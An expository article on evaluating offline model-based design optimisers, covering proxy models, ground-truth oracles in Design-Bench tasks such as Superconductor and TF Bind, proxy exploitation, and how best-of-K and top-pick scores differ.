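# Evaluating a design optimiser by the true quality of its top proposals

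## Why a design optimiser cannot be judged by its own predictions

Much of engineering and applied science consists of looking for an object that scores well on some measurable property, such as a protein that fluoresces brightly or a material that superconducts at a high temperature. A new measurement may require a laboratory synthesis or a long simulation, but records of past designs and their scores often already exist. Offline model-based optimisation is the search for a high-scoring design using only a fixed dataset of such records, with no new measurements. A design optimiser is a program that carries out this search by fitting a model to the dataset and proposing new designs for which the model predicts high scores. Because the optimiser chooses designs to maximise these predictions, the predictions are poor evidence of how good the designs are.

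### The superconductor task

A superconductor carries current without resistance below a critical temperature, and a higher critical temperature makes it more useful. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a widely used collection of test problems, includes a design task built from a public table of 21,263 superconductors. Each design is a list of 86 numbers giving the amounts of the chemical elements in the material's formula. The optimiser receives the 17,010 materials with the lowest critical temperatures, and the remaining fifth stays hidden. The highest score among the designs it receives is the *dataset best*, here about 74 kelvin.

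The optimiser learns a *proxy* from these records, which is a model that predicts the critical temperature from the formula. It searches for formulas with high predictions and submits K of them, usually 128, as the *proposal batch*. The *ground-truth oracle*, which is reserved for the final evaluation, then scores the batch. For superconductors, the oracle is also a model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) fitted to the whole table. Other tasks use a simulator, a lookup table or a real experiment.

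One or two numbers then stand for the whole batch. *Best-of-K*, also known as the 100th percentile, is the highest ground-truth score in the batch, and *median-of-K*, the 50th percentile, is the middle one. The *top-pick score* is the ground-truth score of the one design that the proxy ranks first. Papers usually report such figures as *normalised scores*:

$$y_{\text{norm}} = \frac{y - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

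Here $y$ is the raw score, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in a reference dataset, which differs between papers. Trabucco and colleagues use the full table, including the hidden part, so the best superconductor in the optimiser's dataset scores 0.400, and a score above 1 beats every material in the table. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the same formula in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, but take the minimum and maximum from the dataset that the optimiser received. The best material in that dataset then scores exactly 1, and a material that scores 0.518 in Design-Bench would score about 1.3.

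Papers on design optimisation use the word "oracle" in two senses. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) and *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) use it for the proxy, the learned model that the optimiser maximises. Trabucco and colleagues use it for the final scorer, as do Kim and colleagues, who call the learned model a "surrogate". When either of the two older papers describes an unreliable oracle, it means that the proxy is unreliable.

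### Climbing the proxy

The simplest optimiser takes two formulas. Write the dataset as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of designs and scores, the unknown true score as $f(x)$, and the proxy as $\hat f_\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights of a neural network. The optimiser first chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error on the N recorded designs:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat f_\phi(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

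It then freezes the weights and changes the design instead, moving it step by step in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat f_{\phi^*}(x_t)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. The Design-Bench version starts a climb from each of the 128 best recorded designs, runs each climb for 200 steps, and uses the 128 end points as the proposal batch.

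The second formula does not include the true score. We can write the prediction as the truth plus an error, $\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$. The slope of the prediction is then the slope of the truth plus the slope of the error, and the climb follows both equally. The fit keeps the error small only near the recorded designs, so a long climb tends to end where the error is large and positive. The errors also compound, because each step starts from a point that earlier errors helped to select. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes this as error propagation away from the dataset.

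Even a proxy with no systematic bias overestimates the candidates it ranks highest. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, consider a search that scores N candidates with a proxy and keeps the top one. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate for the chosen candidate is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$, or $7.4\sigma$ for a million candidates. They also construct cases with independent Gaussian errors in which the overestimate is at least $3.0\sigma$ for the same number of candidates. They call this overestimate the "selection tax". It grows slowly with N and occurs even when the candidates resemble the data the proxy was trained on.

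### Why the optimiser must leave the data anyway

An optimiser is useful only if it beats the best design in the dataset, which anyone can look up. That usually means proposing something unlike the recorded designs, so keeping every proposal close to them, where the proxy is most reliable, would usually prevent the optimiser from finding a better one.

An optimiser can find a design better than any in its dataset when the score has parts that the proxy can learn separately. Trabucco and colleagues give the example of $f(x, y) = -x^2 - y^2$, whose maximum is 0 at the origin. Suppose the dataset contains the designs (0, 3), which scores −9, and (2, 0), which scores −4. A proxy that has learned the effect of each variable can combine x = 0 from the first design with y = 0 from the second to reach (0, 0), which is not in the dataset.

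Trabucco and colleagues' gradient-ascent method beat the best design in the dataset on two tasks and fell short on a third. On superconductors it reached a normalised best-of-128 of 0.518, or about 96 kelvin, against the dataset best of 0.400. On a task of designing short DNA sequences that bind a given protein, it reached 0.977 against 0.439. On Ant Morphology, where the design is the body of a simulated four-legged robot, it reached only 0.293 against 0.565. The robot search started from the best recorded bodies, including the one that scored 0.565, so 200 steps up the proxy made the best design in the batch much worse. Trabucco and colleagues advise a step size small enough that the prediction rises during the climb, so someone watching only the predictions would expect progress on all three tasks.

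### A proxy that keeps rising while the truth falls

Brookes and colleagues constructed a simple example in which the design is a single number $x$ and the true score is the sum of two Gaussian bumps. They generated two training sets, one covering half of the domain and the other covering all of it, and added a little random noise to the scores. They then fitted a neural network with two hidden layers to each set to predict the score, and gave its predictions a constant variance equal to the network's mean squared error on held-out points.

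The proxy trained on only half the domain predicts increasing scores in a region where the true score drops rapidly to zero. An optimiser that starts among the data and follows the proxy's slope will move into that region, and the predicted score will improve at every step. The proxy's uncertainty estimate cannot be used to detect the error, because its variance is the same everywhere. The proxy trained on the whole domain has the same form but no error this severe, so the difference comes from where the training data lay.

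Their remedy was to stop maximising the proxy outright. They fitted a probability density $p_0(x)$ to the recorded designs and looked for designs likely under

$$p(x \mid S) \propto P(S \mid x)\,p_0(x)$$

where $S$ is the event that the score exceeds a high threshold and $P(S \mid x)$ is the proxy's probability for that event. A design now has to look promising to the proxy and also resemble the data. In the half-domain case the peak of this combined density lies near a local maximum of the truth, and the true score there is higher than at the proxy's own maximum. Brookes and colleagues offer the example as intuition only, and grant that a density of this sort can mislead a search in other settings. It would, for instance, hold back an optimiser whose proxy happened to be right about a distant peak.

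Two terms describe what went wrong. The *proxy gap* is the predicted score minus the ground-truth score, averaged over a stated set of designs $B$:

$$\text{gap}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big)$$

A positive gap means overestimation. The set has to be stated because the gap can be negligible on one set and huge on another. A squared-error fit with a free constant term makes the gap zero over the training data, regardless of its size elsewhere. Fannjiang and Listgarten's 2020 paper defines a similar-sounding "oracle gap", but that is an average *absolute* difference between two probabilities of meeting the design goal, so overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel.

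*Proxy exploitation* occurs when the optimiser moves to designs that score well only because the proxy is wrong about them. Kim and colleagues call it "objective hacking". A positive gap between predicted and true scores does not establish it alone. For example, a superconductor with a predicted critical temperature of 110 kelvin and a true one of 96 would have a gap of 14 kelvin, but it would still beat the dataset best of 74. If its true critical temperature were 40 kelvin, it would have scored well only because of the proxy's error.

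### Why low held-out error does not settle the matter

The standard check for an ordinary predictive model is to train it on part of the data and measure its error on the rest. This works when future inputs resemble past ones. A design optimiser deliberately breaks that condition. In the superconductor task, every material available for this check has a critical temperature of 74 kelvin or less, but the optimiser is looking for materials above 74 kelvin.

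Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. In design, the shift depends on the training data, because the data determine the proxy, the proxy steers the optimiser, and the optimiser produces the new inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) point out in *Is novelty predictable?* that the problem is circular, since training the proxy to be accurate on the designs would require knowing where they will fall, which depends on the proxy. The optimiser also tends to select designs that the proxy overrates. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) makes this point about aircraft wings, where the search favours shapes that are rare or absent in the training data because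 prediction errors make them look better than they are.

Reweighting might repair the held-out error, but only if the dataset contains some designs from the region the optimiser is searching. Each held-out design $x_i$ would be weighted by $w_i = p_{\text{design}}(x_i)/p_{\text{data}}(x_i)$, the ratio of how often the optimiser visits such designs to how often they appear in the dataset. Fannjiang and Listgarten's 2020 method applies such weights to the training data to refit the proxy as the search moves. They track the resulting loss of usable data with an effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If ten out of 1,000 designs have weight 100 and the others have weight 0.01, the effective sample size is about ten.

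The shift does not need to be large, either. Ma and Zhao prove that a proxy can have an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions account for) arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first. Suppose 100,000 designs have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a proxy predicts every score exactly, except that it gives the worst design 1.01. Its $R^2$ is about 0.9999, and a random check of 1,000 designs would miss the error 99 times in 100, but the optimiser would pick the worst design every time. A proxy with a very low $R^2$ can also pick the best design, since adding 100 to every prediction of a perfect proxy makes its $R^2$ very low without changing its top pick.

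These are constructed extremes, so they may not show how much the problem matters in practice. Ma and Zhao fitted 432 proxies on three design tasks for which they knew every true score, and compared each proxy's $R^2$ with its regret, the true score lost by using the proxy to choose a design. The rank correlation between $R^2$ and regret fell as low as 0.33 in one condition. Good average accuracy is still useful, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the few designs that the optimiser will submit.

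### What recent work has established

Theory now supports the stronger conclusion that, for some problems, no cleverer use of the dataset would help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions accurately on average from a modest number of samples, and an algorithm free to query them can find the minimum efficiently. But no algorithm limited to a feasible number of recorded samples can guarantee a result within much less than 0.5 of the minimum value, or half the full range, because the samples almost never reveal the details that determine where the minimum is. The paper also shows that in several settings, including gradient descent on convex functions, the model only needs to be accurate along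 the optimiser's own path. This is a far weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but held-out error does not measure accuracy along that path.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, question the use of squared error to fit the proxy. An optimiser needs the proxy to rank near-optimal designs above inferior ones, and the exact values matter much less. In one demonstration, they trained proxies on the worst 60% of designs for a standard two-variable test function with three equal peaks. The squared-error proxy flattened the landscape and missed high-scoring regions, while one trained to rank pairs of designs recovered all three peaks. A proxy can evidently fail by underestimating good designs, which the optimiser then never proposes, as well as by overestimating bad ones.

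Some current methods train more cautious or rank-based proxies, some use generative models to produce designs directly, and others learn from sequences of improving designs. A method of the last type, by Qian and colleagues, has the best average rank among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) argues that an optimiser can exploit even a proxy with uncertainty estimates unless designs far from the data are penalised. The gains vary by task. Lyu and colleagues' ranking method scores 0.941 on the robot task where plain gradient ascent scored 0.293. On superconductors it averages 0.506, no better than the 0.518 that Trabucco and colleagues reported for gradient ascent in 2022.

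Lyu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how often a proxy ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one, and the bound grows with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the recorded ones. This result is weaker than Balkanski and Singer's, because a large upper bound does not prove that a search will fail. One would want to know the distance before trusting a proxy, but nobody can compute it from the dataset, because the near-optimal designs are still unknown.

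## Choosing what counts as the true score

An evaluation can expose a proxy's errors only if the ground-truth oracle does not share them. Measuring every proposal in a laboratory is the most direct approach, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers who develop optimisers mostly use substitutes. The eight tasks in Design-Bench use lookup tables, simulators, real training runs of neural networks and models learned from data.

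| Task | What a design is | Designs on record | Given to the optimiser | Ground-truth oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | 65,536 | 32,898 | Lookup table |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence of 10 letters | 1,048,576 | 50,000 | Lookup table |
| Ant Morphology | 60 numbers describing a robot's body | 25,009 | 10,004 | Simulator |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 56 numbers describing a robot's body | 25,009 | 10,004 | Simulator |
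| Hopper Controller | 5,126 weights of a network that steers a robot | 3,200 | 3,200 | Simulator |
| NAS | Layer settings of an image classifier | 2,440 | 1,771 | Training run |
| ChEMBL | Molecule written as 31 symbols | 1,093 | 546 | Random forest |
| Superconductor | Amounts of 86 elements | 21,263 | 17,010 | Random forest |

Most of these counts come from Trabucco and colleagues. The figure of 546 molecules comes from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023). The count of 10,004 robot bodies in each optimiser's dataset comes from *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (Beckham, Piché and colleagues, 2022). Trabucco and colleagues write that they withhold the top 40% of bodies, but 10,004 is about 40% of 25,009, so the optimiser receives only the bottom 40%.

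Trabucco and colleagues call the oracle "exact" in every task except the two that use a random forest. An exact oracle returns the score that the task defines, which can differ from what an engineer wants to know.

### Lookup tables

In the TF Bind tasks, the score is how strongly a particular human protein binds to a short DNA sequence. Biologists had already measured every possible sequence, so the oracle looks up the score in a table and has no model errors for an optimiser to exploit. The best possible normalised score is also known to be 1, so gradient ascent's 0.977 on TF Bind 8 is close to the best any method could achieve. The remaining uncertainty comes from measurement noise, which can inflate the highest measured score.

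Trabucco and colleagues give the number of eight-letter sequences as 65,792, but four letters in eight positions allow only $4^8 = 65{,}536$. The extra 256 are probably duplicates. DNA has two strands, and exactly $4^4 = 256$ eight-letter sequences read the same on both, because their first four letters determine the last four. A table that lists every sequence beside its counterpart on the other strand would contain those 256 twice. The duplicates do no harm to the scores, but they seem to be in the data as well as in the stated count, since the optimiser's 32,898 sequences are about half of 65,792 and clearly more than half of 65,536.

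Lookup tables work only when the space of designs is tiny. The fluorescent protein in another common design task has 237 positions with 20 possible amino acids at each, which gives about $10^{308}$ possible sequences. In TF Bind 8, the optimiser also starts with half of all possible designs, which is an unusually large share.

### Simulators and training runs

A simulator can score any design, including one unlike anything on record. For the two robot-body tasks, the physics simulator MuJoCo runs the proposed robot for 100 time steps and adds up its rewards. A body that did well because of a flaw in the simulated physics would still count as a valid solution to the benchmark, even if it would make a bad robot. Trabucco and colleagues accept this and do not expect the best simulated body to be the best real one.

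The score also depends on the neural network that moves the legs. Trabucco and colleagues trained this controller on bodies scattered around a default design, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for Ant and 0.01 for D'Kitty. They then generated the recorded bodies with searches that started from a much wider scatter, 0.075 for Ant and 0.1 for D'Kitty. A good but unusual body may score poorly because the controller handles it badly. So even this exact oracle has a learned component that is less reliable on bodies far from its training data.

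Hopper has a plainer fault, which is that its oracle does not reproduce the recorded scores. Its designs are controllers for a simulated one-legged robot, and *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* (2022) compares their recorded scores with the oracle's scores for the same designs. The recorded scores range from 87.93 to 1361.61, but the oracle's range only from 56.26 to 786.79. On the normalised scale, the best recorded design has a score of 1, but the oracle would give it 0.55 at most. An optimiser that resubmitted that design unchanged would appear to have made it much worse. Anyone can check a benchmark for this fault before using it, with only the recorded designs, their scores and the oracle.

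In the neural architecture search (NAS) task, the oracle trains each proposed image classifier for 20 passes through the data and measures its accuracy on test images. This is a real measurement, though of a briefly trained network. Scoring 128 proposals in each of eight repeated runs requires 1,024 training runs per optimiser. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) leaves the task out because it takes so much computation.

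### Functions with a known formula

Another way to get an exact score is to invent the objective. *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (2024) introduces Ehrlich functions, which imitate some of the difficulties of designing proteins and take little compute. *A survey and benchmark of high-dimensional Bayesian optimization of discrete sequences* (2024) describes how a program builds one from a random seed. The program first makes a table that forbids some letters from following others, which makes many sequences infeasible. It then picks several short motifs that the table allows, and sets the spacing at which each motif's letters must appear.

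For a feasible sequence $x$ and $c$ motifs, the score is a product:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{c} h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the largest share of motif $i$ that appears anywhere in the sequence with the right spacing, rounded down to one of a few levels. With two motifs of four letters each, a sequence that contains all of one motif and half of the other scores $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Because the $h_i$ values are multiplied, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the sequence, as often happens in proteins. A perfect sequence scores 1 by construction, so an evaluator can tell when an optimiser has solved the problem. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) lists this as a design goal, along with low cost and enough difficulty to separate good methods from bad ones.

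The drawback of synthetic functions is their lack of realism. Kim and colleagues argue that success on them may not carry over to real problems, and that they lack the rich patterns that deep networks benefit from. Ehrlich functions partly address this objection because they include hard constraints and abrupt changes in score. A high score is still evidence only that the optimiser can solve synthetic problems of this type, not that a proposed protein would work.

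### A learned oracle is a second proxy

For ChEMBL and Superconductor, true scores would require new experiments. Trabucco and colleagues instead score designs with a random forest fitted to all the records, including the ones they hide from the optimiser. This oracle is also learned from data, so its errors can inflate a design's score, just as the proxy's can. Beckham and colleagues warn that such a scorer can overrate generated designs and make an optimiser look much better than it is.

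A forest could predict a high critical temperature for a material that no chemist could make, because it has no way to reject a formula. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests to the amounts of the elements and returns the average critical temperature of the recorded materials that passed the same tests. Suppose one tree tests only for more than 1.5 atoms of copper and more than 0.5 of barium before it assigns a high temperature. Any list of 86 numbers that passes both tests gets that temperature, whatever the other 84 numbers are.

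The risk is greatest when the oracle and the proxy share data or a model class, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes. In Superconductor, the optimiser's 17,010 records make up 80% of the data used to train the oracle, a random forest. A wrong measurement among them could raise both the proxy's score and the oracle's. If the proxy were also a random forest, the two models would probably err on similar designs, and the proxy gap would look smaller than it is.

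Trabucco and colleagues report a held-out rank correlation of 0.921 for the Superconductor forest (0.9155 in their appendix). A correlation of 1 would mean the forest put the held-out materials in exactly the right order. But those materials are real compounds from the same table as the training data, while an optimiser's proposals are artificial formulas selected for high predictions. The correlation also covers the whole temperature range, so a forest could achieve most of it by separating poor superconductors from good ones while ordering the best ones badly.

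Trabucco and colleagues tried and discarded a protein task whose oracle, a neural network, had a held-out rank correlation of 0.85. The oracle still gave eight of the ten optimisers a score of 0.864 or 0.865, so good held-out ranking evidently did not make it useful for telling optimised designs apart.

The 0.921 is also in some doubt. *ExPT* (2023) plots the recorded critical temperatures against the Design-Bench oracle's predictions, finds only a weak correlation and drops the task. That weak correlation is hard to reconcile with the 0.921, since a forest normally fits its own training data better than held-out data. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) had already noted that the approximate oracles may not reproduce the recorded scores.

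For ChEMBL, Trabucco and colleagues chose their assay (a laboratory test of molecules) because a random forest could predict it relatively well. The forest's held-out rank correlation was 0.714 on this assay and below 0.5 on most others. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization* lists 0.792 for the same task. Choosing a predictable assay is a sensible way to get a good oracle, but it probably also favours tasks on which an optimiser's proxy works unusually well.

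### Why a random forest cannot register a record

A random forest has a more basic limit that better data of the same range would not remove. Each tree returns an average of recorded scores, and the forest averages the trees. Its output for a design $x$ is therefore a weighted average of the scores $y_i$ in its training data:

$$f_{\text{forest}}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i(x) = 1$$

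The forest's score is a weighted average of recorded scores, so it can never exceed the highest one. The highest critical temperature in the superconductor table is about 185 kelvin. If an optimiser proposed a material that really superconducted at 200 kelvin, the forest would still score it at about 185 or less. No optimiser can therefore get a normalised score above 1 on this task.

The practical ceiling is probably even lower, because a standard random forest fits each tree to a random resample of the data, which omits any given record about 37% of the time. Trees fitted without the material that has the top temperature cannot predict that temperature unless another material shares it.

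The ceiling prevents an absurd formula from getting an absurdly high score, while leaving room for real progress to show. *RoMA* (2021) describes a molecule task, also scored by a random forest, that withholds the best fifth of its records from the optimiser so that it can improve on its data while the forest can still score the new designs accurately. The superconductor forest was similarly trained on thousands of real materials between 74 kelvin, the best in the optimiser's dataset, and the maximum of 185. A reported 96 kelvin is therefore within the temperature range of the forest's training data, even if the formula is unlike the materials in it.

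The forest's predictions are weighted averages of recorded scores, so they cannot fall below the lowest recorded score either. If the forest and the normalisation use the same full dataset, as Trabucco and colleagues describe, every normalised ChEMBL score must lie between 0 and 1. But the published median-of-128 scores for nine of the ten optimisers are between −1.7 and −1.9. In the best-of-128 results, the model inversion networks optimiser scores higher than a gradient-ascent variant before normalisation (42,733 against 32,617) but lower after it (0.000 against 0.653). Normalisation cannot reverse an order, so the raw scores, the normalised scores or both must be wrong in the published tables.

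### Keeping the oracle apart from the proxy

Two of the earlier papers used different types of model for the oracle and the proxy. Brookes and colleagues used neural networks as proxies. For the oracle, they fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to measurements of protein fluorescence and treated its average prediction as the truth. Fannjiang and Listgarten also used neural networks as proxies, but their oracle for superconductors was a set of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Using different model types makes it less likely that a quirk of one type will raise both scores, though an error in the underlying measurements still can.

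Brookes and colleagues replaced the measured fluorescence of each training protein with the Gaussian process's value. Fannjiang and Listgarten drew artificial materials from a distribution fitted to real ones and labelled them with the boosted trees' predictions plus a little noise. In both experiments the oracle is the truth by definition, because it also produced the scores used to train the proxy. The drawback is that every score comes from a model. Design-Bench instead gives the optimiser real measurements and scores its proposals with a random forest, so the data are more realistic but the oracle's scores can differ from them.

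In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) tested whether optimisers exploit learned scorers. They searched for molecules that a classifier predicted to be active against a drug target. They also trained two control classifiers for the same target, one on the same data with a different random seed and one on a separate half of the data. During the search, the guiding classifier's scores rose well above the controls' scores, which suggests that the search found molecules suited to one particular model and its training data.

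Langevin and colleagues (2022) disputed that reading in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They traced the divergence to the classifiers, which already disagreed about molecules in the original data. With more suitable predictive models, the generated molecules scored well on both the guiding and control classifiers. A gap between two learned models is therefore not enough to prove exploitation. An evaluator should first measure how much the models disagree on ordinary designs with similarly high predictions. Agreement between the models also proves little about the real molecules, since both models may be wrong.

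### What learned oracles are good for

Trabucco and colleagues concede that their learned oracles may be inaccurate and make the benchmark less realistic. They consider the trade-off "worthwhile to make benchmarking practical", because a benchmark without such oracles would exclude the many problems whose true scores require physical experiments. They add that the optimiser still learns from real data, and that the oracle has much more data than the optimiser. For superconductors, the oracle has only 25% more records, but the extra records are the high-scoring ones that matter most. This is a reasonable defence of using a forest to compare optimisers, but it would not support a claim that an optimiser had discovered a better superconductor.

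Later papers use only some of the tasks. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two TF Bind tasks, Ant, D'Kitty and Superconductor. It omits Hopper, NAS and ChEMBL, as does *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, which excludes Hopper because its implementation is faulty, NAS because it takes too much computation, and ChEMBL because almost all methods get the same result. Tan and colleagues add four space-mission tasks from a newer collection, SOO-Bench, which do distinguish between methods. On three of the four, gradient ascent made essentially no improvement on the best recorded design, while a different search over the same kind of proxy improved on it substantially.

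Comparing optimisers with a learned oracle is sound only if the oracle ranks them correctly. *RECOB* (Xie, Wan and Chen, 2026) tests this more directly than Design-Bench does. Its 14 single-objective tasks come from physical experiments in chemistry and materials science, and each has a learned oracle. The optimisers may query the oracle during the search, so the setting is not offline, but the same condition applies.

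Xie and colleagues set standards in advance for admitting tasks. They split each dataset five times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and keep repeated measurements of the same conditions on the same side of the split. For the upper of two tiers, a task needs at least 50 measurements, an average $R^2$ of at least 0.50 and an average correlation of at least 0.70, among other criteria. Ten tasks qualified for this tier, and four more entered the lower one, where the minimum $R^2$ is 0.20. The weakest oracle admitted has an $R^2$ of only 0.26. The accuracy thresholds apply to held-out data, so they do not show how an oracle behaves on optimised designs.

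Xie and colleagues therefore ran two further checks. They first retrained the oracles with different random seeds, and the overall ranking of ten optimisers hardly changed. This rules out the choice of seed as an explanation for the ranking, but the retrained oracles learned from the same measurements and could share the same errors. The second check replaced the learned oracle with recorded results, restricting the optimisers to conditions that chemists had tested. The broad groups of stronger and weaker optimisers stayed the same, but the exact order changed on some tasks. A small lead under a learned oracle is thus weak evidence that one optimiser is better than another.

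## Choosing which proposals to score, and how many

An optimiser can generate thousands of designs, so an evaluator has to decide which ones to score with the ground-truth oracle. Scoring every design would take very little compute when the oracle is a lookup table or a random forest, but most researchers still score a limited selection, as a laboratory would have to. They choose the selection in different ways, and the method affects how high the reported score is and whether it reflects the loss in quality from trusting the proxy.

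### Reasons for a small batch

Fannjiang and Listgarten score only the designs that the proxy rates highly, to imitate a practitioner with limited experimental resources who can measure only the most promising candidates. Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, instead point out that laboratories can synthesise a batch of designs in parallel and then use the ones that perform best.

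Trabucco and colleagues define the task as turning a dataset into one design with the highest possible true score. They observe that producing a single optimal design from fixed data is very difficult, so evaluators usually let an optimiser submit K candidates and report a percentile of the candidates' true scores.

These reasons lead to different evaluations. If measurements are scarce, someone has to choose among the candidates before measuring them, usually with only a proxy model as a guide, so the reported score should be lower when the proxy chooses badly. If a laboratory can measure the whole batch, the proxy's ranking within the batch doesn't matter, because the laboratory will keep whichever design measures best. The argument from difficulty is the weakest guide to practice. A batch gives an optimiser more attempts without making any of them better, and an engineer who can afford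 to build only one aircraft wing still needs to know how good the first choice will be.

### Letting the proxy choose

In their protein experiment, Brookes and colleagues used the proxy's predictions to sort the designs before looking at any true scores:

1. Run the optimiser until it has drawn 10,000 candidate proteins, and record the proxy's prediction for each.
2. Group the candidates by the percentile of their predictions, using the 50th, 80th, 95th and 100th percentiles over the whole run.
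3. Average the true scores within each group.

This gives four numbers for each optimiser. If the proxy is a good guide, the group with the highest predictions also has the highest true average, and the other groups follow in order. If the optimiser has exploited the proxy, the groups fall out of this order or reverse it. A reader can therefore detect the problem from the true scores without knowing how large the predictions were. Brookes and colleagues also name the protein that each method would deliver in practice, which is the one with the highest prediction because a real user would not know the true scores. The true score of that protein is the top-pick score.

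Fannjiang and Listgarten used a related procedure for superconductors:

1. At each iteration of the search, draw 17,015 materials and record the proxy's prediction for each.
2. Find the iteration at which the 80th percentile of the predictions is highest.
3. Keep the materials from that iteration whose predictions are above the 80th percentile.
4. Score them with the ground-truth oracle, and report the median, the maximum and several other statistics.

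The procedure selects materials in the order a laboratory would, but the top fifth of 17,015 is about 3,400, far more than most laboratories could synthesise. The test is still demanding because step 2 picks the iteration at which the proxy predicts the best scores, and those predictions may be wrong. For one evolutionary search with a fixed proxy, the typical error on the selected materials was more than 27,000 kelvin. An evaluator who picked the iteration by its true scores could easily have missed that failure.

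The maximum in step 4 depends on both models, because the proxy selects a fifth of the materials and the ground-truth oracle then identifies the best of those. An optimiser can get a high maximum even if its proxy orders those 3,400 materials at random, provided at least one of them is good.

### Scoring everything the optimiser submits

Design-Bench does not use the proxy after the optimiser submits its designs. The ground-truth oracle scores all K = 128 designs, and the evaluator reports the 100th and 50th percentiles of the true scores, averaged over eight runs. The optimiser does not have to pick a best design from the 128, so it does well on the 100th percentile if one design is excellent, whatever the proxy predicted for it and however poor the other 127 are.

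Trabucco and colleagues credit this "percentile of top K" convention to Kumar and Levine's *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* (2019). That paper reports the maximum and 50th-percentile fluorescence of 100 samples for a protein task, but the experiment was different. The paper presents the task as one with active data collection, in which each optimiser may query a scorer a limited number of times. The scorer was one of the learned models released by Brookes and colleagues, so the optimisers were in effect querying a proxy.

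The meaning of the maximum is also unclear. The caption describes it as the maximum of 100 samples, but the text describes it as the true score of the optimisation's output, which could mean a single chosen design. Kumar and Levine likewise reported a typical and a best result on the offline task of generating the youngest-looking face. The average apparent age was 13.6 years and the youngest was 12.2, based on comparisons by 13 people.

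The number 128 appears in Fu and Levine's paper, which uses six tasks from a version of Design-Bench that was then under anonymous review. They report the 100th and 50th percentiles of the true scores, averaged over 16 runs. They attribute the protocol to Brookes and colleagues and to Fannjiang and Listgarten, although neither group's paper scored a final batch of 128. The stated reasons for using a batch are reasons to keep it small, not to choose 128 in particular. The number may have been chosen only because it is a power of two, like many batch sizes in machine learning.

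Later work has kept the convention. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, modify 11 existing optimisers by penalising proxies whose predictions change sharply when their weights change slightly. They score 128 designs in each of eight runs and calculate the 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. The main text gives only the 100th, and the other two are in an appendix for lack of space.

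### Two meanings of "100th percentile"

For Brookes and colleagues, the 100th percentile is the proxy's favourite. In Design-Bench, it is the design that turns out to be best. The difference is easy to see with five imaginary superconductors from an optimiser whose dataset best is 74 kelvin:

| Design | Predicted critical temperature (kelvin) | True critical temperature (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 40 |
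| B | 100 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 96 |
| D | 90 | 80 |
| E | 85 | 60 |

If the designs are sorted by prediction, the 100th percentile is design A, with a true temperature of 40 kelvin, but if they are sorted by true temperature, it is design C, at 96 kelvin. A reader would conclude from the first figure that the optimiser fell far short of its dataset, and from the second that the optimiser comfortably beat it. The 50th percentile also changes, from C at 96 kelvin when sorted by prediction to B at 70 kelvin when sorted by true temperature.

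For any batch $B$, with proxy $\hat f$ and true score $f$, the two versions of the 100th percentile obey

$$f\Big(\arg\max_{x \in B} \hat f(x)\Big) \;\le\; \max_{x \in B} f(x)$$

The left side is the top-pick score and the right side is best-of-K. They are equal only when the proxy's top-ranked design is also the best in the batch, or tied for best. Switching from top-pick to best-of-K can therefore raise a reported score but never lower it. The difference between them is the true score a user would lose by building only the top-ranked design, which is 56 kelvin in the example.

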